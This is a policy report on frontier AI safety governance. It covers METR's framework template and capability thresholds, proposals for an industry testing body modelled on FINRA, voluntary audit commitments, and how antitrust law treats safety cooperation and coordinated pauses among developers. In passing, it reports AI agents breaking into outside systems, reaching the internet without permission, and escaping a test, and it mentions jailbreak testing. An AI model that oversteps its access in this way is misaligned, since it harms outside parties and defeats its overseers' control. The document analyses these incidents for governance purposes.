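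METR filled in many of the blanks. Its template, last updated in August 2025, is a complete example of a framework for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the Code, and METR put it in the public domain so that anyone could copy it. It includes measurable thresholds, such as these:

- **Cyberattacks:** a model can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.
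- **Biological and chemical weapons:** a model makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR suggests treating a model as having reached this level if it does as well on biology tests as the three models that prompted precautions in 2025.
- **AI research:** a model can complete, with 50 per cent reliability, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it makes researchers more than twice as productive.

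Each threshold comes with safeguards. Before releasing a model that reached the biological threshold, a company would check the identity of customers who wanted advanced help with biology, monitor for misuse and filter the model's answers. It would also confirm that thousands of hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around all the safeguards.

METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough and that the template is not necessarily what it considers a good framework. For manipulation, the template has a placeholder where the developer is supposed to write its own measurable threshold. Some of the numbers will go out of date as models improve, so the template requires every company to update them by keeping at least one threshold beyond what its current models can do.

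Even a detailed template leaves some knowledge out. METR's template requires testers to use the best available methods for bringing out a model's abilities, which rules out a ten-minute limit like the one in the engineer's flawed test. But a tester who had never seen a model run out of time could agree with the rule and still leave the limit in place.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most capable AI models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would pay for the body and the US government would back it. Its board would have a majority of independent technical experts, along with people from industry, government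 and the open-source community.

At first, companies would voluntarily hand over a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. The rules would cover frontier models from any country but exempt start-ups and universities. Hassabis thought companies would want to take part because being tested would mark them as important.

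The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in June for something stronger, a federal agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral questioned how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Once the tests were compulsory, a ban on American sales would put some pressure on a Chinese company, but it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone could download.

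Hassabis wanted the companies to provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading experts and pay for a lot of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). This is a practical way to get capable testers, since testers who know less than the developers cannot check their work. It also means that the companies would pay their own testers. An independent majority on the board would help only if the companies could not cut the budget when they disliked a result.

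### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later.

The three companies first wanted a body under federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the order did not win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google,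 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without government oversight.

They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No launch seems to have been announced by early December, so it is premature to describe it as an existing organisation.

The fullest account of what it might do comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language article based on The Information's reporting. The working group had discussed four functions:

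- supporting tests by outsiders before companies release a model
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out promises they have already made
- setting qualifications for auditors and the firms that employ them

The group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but several members doubted that it had the resources to do all that was needed. The group was also considering candidates for chief executive, chair or adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. It had not approached all the candidates.

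Shared rules for reporting incidents could do the most to spread safety knowledge. The authority could set a lower reporting threshold than California's and send each lesson to every member, as INPO does in the nuclear industry. Nothing reported so far indicates whether other developers would see the incident reports.

Qualified auditors might also pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. Someone who examined tests at five companies would notice habits that staff at any one of them took for granted, much as an insurer's inspectors did when they examined the boilers of competing firms. The auditor's confidentiality agreement would have to allow them to share at least general lessons that don't name a company.

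One sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern. Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning a second body, the industry authority. It would have a stronger claim to be different from the Forum if it could make its members do something they did not want to do.

### Where FINRA gets its power

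FINRA can do that because of federal law. Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act in 1938 to let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator. With few exceptions, a firm that trades shares for the public must join such an association, which in practice means FINRA.

A firm that FINRA expels loses the right to do most of its business. FINRA can also fine its members and demand their records. Individual brokers must register with FINRA, usually after passing exams, and a broker it bars cannot move to another member firm. In that respect, brokers' duties follow them from job to job, as a professional's do.

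The government also supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and a firm that still disagrees can go to court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

The planned AI authority would have none of this. Suppose it required members to report within five days whenever a model reached the internet without permission, and a member did not report it for two months. The authority could criticise the company, withdraw a certificate or expel it, but the company could go on selling its models. The company could also refuse to hand over its records, or leave before the authority reached a decision. A developer that expected to break the rules could decline to join.

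Outside organizations can also put pressure on members, as insurers and the federal nuclear regulator did for INPO. Large customers could refuse to buy from a developer without a certificate, and governments could write the authority's standards into law, as American states did with the boiler code. Australia could do this in its planned law, whose drafters could borrow from an industry standard if a good one existed in time. The law would require frontier developers to report incidents, maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and publish safety frameworks, with "significant penalties" for noncompliance, according to Piper Alderman.

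Government backing has risks of its own. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Critics of Hassabis's July proposal similarly worried that it would let the US government switch off a model whenever it liked. FINRA's example suggests a partial answer, since the law makes membership compulsory but lets the brokers' own body draft most of the rules. An AI authority set up this way would still need to withstand political pressure from its supervisor.

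### Auditors by 31 December

While the authority remained a plan, the White House obtained some promises directly. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised internal controls on what their models could do, outside audits, and a review by an independent committee of the board. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

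The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Some of these controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they will aim to hold the first board review. The dates are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

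The companies will hire auditors a month before their safety standards are due, and before any authority exists to decide who is qualified to be an auditor. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so six auditors could each approve a different level of safety. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, and could limit what they examine. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for instance, called for an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures worked.

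Even so, these audits could help prepare for a common standard. The auditors will find out which records companies keep and which questions their staff cannot answer. The authority could start from the methods that worked if the auditors publish them, but if each company keeps its audit confidential, whoever writes the standard may have to learn the same things again.

Other recent agreements are too general to audit. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies attended the launch at Buckingham Palace of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles sponsored. One principle is that developers and users of AI "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis, who gave up running Google's AI efforts in August but still chairs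 DeepMind, was the best-known supporter. Such a principle may help people agree on an aim, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether a test had run long enough.

### Would the standards shut out smaller developers?

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, The Straits Times reported, objected over who writes them, who can take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies and had the lowest score in SaferAI's assessment, so it has its own reasons to dislike their standards. But the suspicion is reasonable, because guilds also wrote entry rules in the name of skill that protected their members' incomes.

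The simplest way a standard can exclude developers is by costing too much to meet. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. These figures are illustrative, but much of the work of testing a model is the same whatever the size of its developer.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, object more specifically that many standard safeguards depend on customers reaching the model through the developer's own computers, where it can check their identity, watch for misuse and block an account. A developer that has released a model's weights can do none of this. METR's template therefore rules out open release for any model that reaches its biological threshold. A smaller company could not meet this rule by spending more, because the rule forbids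 the way it distributes its product. The rule may still be right, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Hassabis tried to answer these objections in advance by exempting start-ups and giving the open-source community a place on the board. The three companies' plan is less clear. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not face evaluation in the first round but could later, if their models became capable enough. The authority would set that threshold. Exemption would save these developers money for now, but their larger competitors might finish writing the rules before the rules applied to them. Giving these developers votes from the beginning would answer Gomez better than exempting them.

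Common standards can also help small companies. METR's template is free, and a start-up that copied it would save months of work. A single audit that every customer accepted would cost less than a separate inspection for each customer. Whether standards help or exclude small companies probably depends on who can vote on them and whether the thresholds are based on what a model can do rather than who made it.

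Meta has objected mainly to rules with legal force. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way. Zuckerberg later opposed the White House's draft order but signed its voluntary agreement, calling it "a start".

Leaving out a company like Meta would also weaken the standards. Meta's framework scored highest of the twelve for modelling risks, because it described concrete scenarios and the steps by which a model could lead to disaster. Without Meta, the authority would lose that expertise. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also took into account the risks that competitors were already creating, so if Meta released a dangerous model outside the common rules, members with such clauses could cite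 it as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

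## Competition law and cooperation on safety

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so any safety standard they write together is also an agreement among competitors. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts such agreements. In autumn 2026, AI executives, officials and lawyers argued over whether this law was keeping developers from sharing safety knowledge, or whether it already allowed enough sharing and an exemption would mostly protect the largest companies.

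### Agreements that restrain trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

Courts normally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less as illegal per se. They condemn these agreements without asking why the competitors made them, because such agreements so often harm buyers. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. If two carmakers pooled their engineers to develop a better brake, for example, a court would weigh the benefit to buyers against any loss of competition.

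Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model for six months does not violate it, but two developers that promise each other to delay might.

Losing an antitrust case is expensive because customers who sue can collect three times what they lost. If a court found that an agreement between AI companies had cost subscribers $50 million, the companies would owe them $150 million. Even if federal officials promise not to sue, customers and state attorneys general still can.

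### The engineers' ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers once prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price. Clients had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the society argued that the rule protected the public because price competition would lead to deceptively low bids, and then to inferior work that might endanger people.

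In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that price competition among engineers endangered the public, without deciding whether it did. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so judges could not ask whether a particular industry would be safer without it. The Court called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that making exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

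The Court accepted that a code of ethics could forbid deceptive bids, and that ethical rules could sometimes help competition work. But the society had gone too far by banning all competitive bids, including honest ones. Engineers could still promise to hold public safety paramount and refuse to approve a dangerous design.

O'Keefe (2021) points out in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that the engineers' losing argument is very similar to a common argument for slowing down AI. In both arguments, competition pushes people to spend too little on safety, and the public bears the risk.

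### A professional code against unsafe AI

In a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe considers how a court would treat a professional code barring AI engineers from building unsafe AI. An agreement among competitors not to make a certain product is usually illegal per se. O'Keefe argues that such a code might still be judged under the rule of reason, because the Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient with professions than with ordinary businesses.

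In 1975 the US Supreme Court struck down a schedule of minimum fees for lawyers, but said in a footnote that a profession's public service might justify treating some of its rules differently. In 1999 it called for a full examination of the effects of a dental association's limits on advertising low prices, because patients find it hard to judge a dentist's claims and the limits might have protected them from misleading advertisements.

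From these and other cases, O'Keefe derives three conditions for judging a professional rule by its effects:

1. A professional body issues it.
2. It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
3. It tries to correct a market failure, such as customers knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

He thinks a code against unsafe AI could plausibly meet all three. Engineering is a recognised profession, the code would ban a defective product instead of setting a price or a quota, and AI engineers know far more than their customers about whether a model is safe.

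His closest precedent comes from medicine. The American Medical Association had told doctors not to associate professionally with people whose methods had no scientific basis, and it applied this rule to chiropractors. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that the association's concern for patients was enough to avoid per se treatment. But after a second trial, a judge found the boycott illegal under the rule of reason.

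O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for applying the rule of reason to such a code, not that the code would survive it or be legal. He also points out that the benefits must go to customers, so the danger to everyone else does not count as the market failure. This is a serious limitation, because a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon may work perfectly well for the customer who pays for it. The code's defenders would have to argue mainly that it protected buyers from faults they could not detect, even though the main reason to want a code is the danger to outsiders.

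Who wrote the code would also matter. A society of engineers like the Association for Computing Machinery might count as a professional body, but three companies would have trouble claiming to be one. O'Keefe suggests engineers arguably have no financial interest in such a code, which would help in court. This is doubtful at AI companies, where many employees own shares and could profit if a rule kept competitors out. But the dentists had a financial interest too, and the Court still gave their rule a full examination.

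The paper does not define "unsafe", and the definition would probably matter a great deal to a court. A ban on models that give working instructions for nerve gas is easy to describe as a rule about defective products. If the code banned any model more capable than those already on sale, it would look much more like an agreement to stop competing.

### Four kinds of cooperation, from least to most risky

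No court appears to have ruled on safety cooperation among AI developers, so the ranking below is an inference from older cases and lawyers' recent analyses.

| What rival developers do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share a vulnerability | Low | Each still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge |
| Agree on a test method | Fairly low | A common test can help buyers, but companies can design it to hurt a competitor |
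| Agree on a release threshold | High | Each gives up its freedom to sell a model that fails |
| Agree to slow development | Highest | It resembles an agreement to produce less, which is usually illegal per se |

If a developer warns its rivals that a ten-minute time limit in their tests is making their models look safer than they are, the warning helps them fix the tests and reveals nothing about the developer's prices or plans. The competition-law risk would rise if the developer added that it was postponing its next model until March, since rivals could use that to time their own releases. A legal analysis on Mondaq advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions.

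**Agreeing on a test method.** The Supreme Court discussed private standards in a 1988 case about steel and plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Steel producers had packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against plastic conduit. The Court observed that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. But it thought safety standards could benefit competition if they rested on objective expert judgement and members with something to gain could not bias the process.

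An AI test can be unintentionally biased. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its software required the models to use tools in an unfamiliar way, which made them perform worse. If an industry body had adopted that software and customers had relied on the scores, OpenAI could have lost sales because of a formatting choice. Developers would reduce the legal risk and the errors by letting competitors examine a test before adopting it.

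If AI companies agree on a release threshold, they make a test result a condition for selling a model. They could defend the threshold as an ordinary safety standard, but they would still be agreeing to keep some products off the market. The legal risk would be lower if an independent body published a threshold and each company decided separately whether to follow it. The planned industry authority could work this way, but companies could then ignore the threshold when it was inconvenient.

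*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models. They would resume once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the risk is low, but the pause would probably have little effect because no company can be confident that the others will stop. A formal agreement would work better but might be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though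 one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Firm promises, notifications, inspections and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the companies had an agreement.

The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the way companies frame their cooperation matters, because a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. But companies that had agreed on a timetable could hardly rely on careful wording to hide it.

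The decision against the engineers makes it hard to defend a pause on public safety grounds, even under the rule of reason. Felstead suggests a court might be more sympathetic because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not customers. But on O'Keefe's reading of the cases, benefits to those people would not count. The companies could avoid most of the problem if Congress required them to stop at a defined threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

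The EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they improve production or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In principle, a company can try to justify any agreement under these four conditions, whereas American courts do not hear justifications for agreements that are illegal per se. An agreement to hold back products would still be difficult to justify in Europe. In the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined proposals for cooperation among AI developers under the EU rules and found possible conflicts, but also ways to reduce them through careful design.

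### Withdrawn guidelines and a bill in Congress

In 2000 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust law, published general guidelines on how they assessed collaborations between competitors. These included "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they thought parts were outdated and no longer reflected the law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented.

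The two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines in 2026, and several groups asked them to cover AI safety. Meanwhile, companies heard mixed messages that would have done little to reassure a cautious lawyer. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating against Chinese companies that copied their models. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he declined to comment on that case. He said he was open to "creative solutions" but that his team would crack down on unlawful collaboration.

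On 23 July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a limited exemption, together with two members of the House. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes what it would cover. Companies could exchange information and help one another to deal with six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
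- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure
- substantial loss of the ability to oversee a system or turn it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weaknesses that let intruders into a system, if they create one of these dangers or one of the four countries directs the intrusion

The Banks–Schiff bill would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI to address these risks. The bill covers a narrow set of dangers, but it would protect even the riskiest of the four kinds of cooperation.

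The bill has several safeguards against abuse. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would need internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law, or a good-faith plan that was likely to increase the danger.

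The requirement to act "only" for safety could be hard to meet, because most such cooperation would also help somebody's business. Stopping a Chinese company from copying Claude protects Anthropic's revenue as well as national security. A developer that is a few months behind would benefit commercially if everyone agreed to pause, even if it sincerely feared an accident. If courts read the requirement strictly, the exemption might protect very little, but a loose reading could let companies use it to cover ordinary collusion.

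Supporters also tried to pass an exemption as part of the annual defence bill. Gold (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier that year. Congressional leaders had not released the final bill as of 4 December. Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) reported that the bill would include three measures on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but did not mention the exemption. It is unclear whether the exemption survived the negotiations.

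### A request for a waiver and a lawsuit

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

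The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Antitrust law probably allows rivals to discuss how a model escaped from a test, but an agreement on how fast to train their next models is much riskier. Amodei wanted coordination on development limits as well as common safety standards, and he acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult.

About a week after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, and asked to represent other subscribers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the events that led up to the suit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed with Amodei the day the essay came out and promised to match his commitment.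 Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment.

The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Their most obvious evidence is Altman's reply, in which he publicly offered to do what a competitor was doing. The companies can answer that each reacted independently to a published essay and to alarming incidents. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, after further reports of its agents breaking into outside systems, so it had its own reason to pause. The case against Google and SpaceXAI looks weaker, because endorsing an essay is not a promise to slow down.

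Whatever the result, the suit shows that AI companies can face private antitrust claims even when the government takes no action. It may also discourage companies from announcing safety measures in response to a rival's, even though outsiders learn more about safety when companies make their commitments public.

Officials were sceptical of an exemption. On 15 September Ferguson said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He compared this to "moat-digging" that would protect leading companies from challengers. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who by then led the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported that his department was considering an update to its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information. He said that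 any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

By early October that had apparently changed. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, the same month, the White House made Ferguson a vice chair of its new AI task force and the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. The FTC was investigating possible harm to consumers, not an antitrust offence. Even so, a company already answering the FTC's questions might hesitate to volunteer details of its work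 with competitors.

### The case for and against an exemption

Felstead and Just Security both argue that legal uncertainty deters useful cooperation, even where a court would eventually allow it. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a rival's model may need to warn the rival that day, but whether the warning is lawful depends on the details. A company lawyer who is unsure has good reason to refuse, because the company would pay for a lawsuit while much of the benefit of the warning would go to its rival and the public. A start-up with no antitrust lawyer may find it even harder to learn whether it can legally share the warning.

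Existing procedures help only some of these companies. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months. A federal law on joint research also gives registered projects some protection. Courts judge them under the rule of reason, and companies that lose normally pay customers' actual losses rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks well-designed safety projects could qualify, but according to Just Security they generally will not, because AI safety work is often too fast and informal for registration. The law also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint slowdown.

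Opponents of an exemption reply that companies can already do the useful safety work without one. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security, and that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same period, argued that existing laws also cover dangerous and defective products. Miller, a practising lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

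Kanter's assurance is useful but limited. He no longer holds office, and even a serving official could not stop subscribers from suing. He and Khan also led the two agencies when the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines, which had given companies some of the clarity they now want. Khan's point is about how the government can punish a company for a dangerous product, so it does not settle whether the company's engineers can contact a competitor without legal risk.

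Opponents have a stronger argument when they warn that an exemption could protect the largest companies from competition. An exemption might, for example, let four leading developers agree that nobody should train a larger model without a $100 million safety programme. That agreement might prevent an accident, but it might also keep out new competitors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which aim mattered more to the developers.

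In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about this. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition. That expert preferred guidance to a new law because officials can change it more easily when technology changes. But companies cannot rely on guidance for long, because the agencies can also withdraw it, as they did in December 2024 with their guidelines on collaboration among competitors.

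### What happened with cybersecurity

Companies once had the same worry about sharing information on cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC reported that some companies hesitated to exchange such information, especially with competitors, because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies said that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

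Their statement covered technical information, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it, but not exchanges about prices, output or business plans. A similar statement for AI could easily cover jailbreaks, weaknesses in test environments and many incident reports. It might also help with test methods, since companies exchange technical details about them for similar reasons. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 approach does not settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

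The statement did not fully satisfy companies, partly because it could not bind states or private plaintiffs. Twenty months later, in December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides that companies do not violate antitrust law when they share certain information, or help one another, for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security concedes that the Act may not have changed much about what companies could legally do, but argues that it made them far more certain of what was legal.

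The agencies' 2014 finding supports the claim that legal doubt can deter harmless sharing, and Congress protected such sharing without allowing competitors to fix prices or limit output. But the Act is a precedent only for exchanging information and related help. The Banks–Schiff bill would also cover coordinated delays, and the Act's record offers little evidence of how safe that part would be.

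Legal protection can also lapse. The 2015 Act expired in September 2025, and in February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September (ABA Banking Journal, *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework*, 2026). It now runs until 11 December 2026. The House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Thirty-five business associations have asked Congress to keep that extension.

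If companies shared much less when the Act lapsed and more after its renewal, that would be good evidence that legal protection affects how much they share. Lawyers and officials have argued about the Act mostly without figures on sharing.

### Is the law really the obstacle?

The best evidence that antitrust law deters AI companies from cooperating concerns the copying of their models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify copying and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. The members had a strong commercial reason to stop the copying, so commercial secrecy was probably not what held them back.

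This evidence has weaknesses. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from legal protection. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns, but they spoke off the record, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers advised. People who helped develop the proposal behind the Banks–Schiff bill wrote the article. By April 2026, without an exemption, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly begun to exchange information about copying.

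Other cooperation has gone ahead. In 2025 the six members of the Forum signed an agreement to share information, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead suggests that the two companies may have limited their tests to released models because they feared regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep their unreleased models secret from a competitor, and there is no direct evidence for either explanation. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was openly working with both of its main rivals.

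Antitrust law does not explain some failures to act on safety knowledge, because they happened within a single company and the law does not prevent a company from listening to its own staff. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet but failed to make the company's leaders see the danger.

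Whether antitrust law is an obstacle therefore seems to depend on what companies want to do. It is a serious barrier to an enforceable agreement to slow down, and a likely one to a binding release threshold. Sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports carries little legal risk, so commercial interests, embarrassment and poor communication probably do more than antitrust law to explain why companies stay silent about them. Even if Congress passed the exemption, an engineer would still need her employer's permission to warn a friend at another company about a flawed test.

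The agencies could test with little effort whether legal doubt is holding companies back, by issuing a statement on AI like their 2014 statement. The Forum could then publish how many vulnerabilities, test failures and near misses its members reported to one another before and after the new statement. A large increase would suggest that legal doubt had been holding them back. If members continued to share jailbreaks but not their own embarrassing failures, an exemption would be unlikely to change that.
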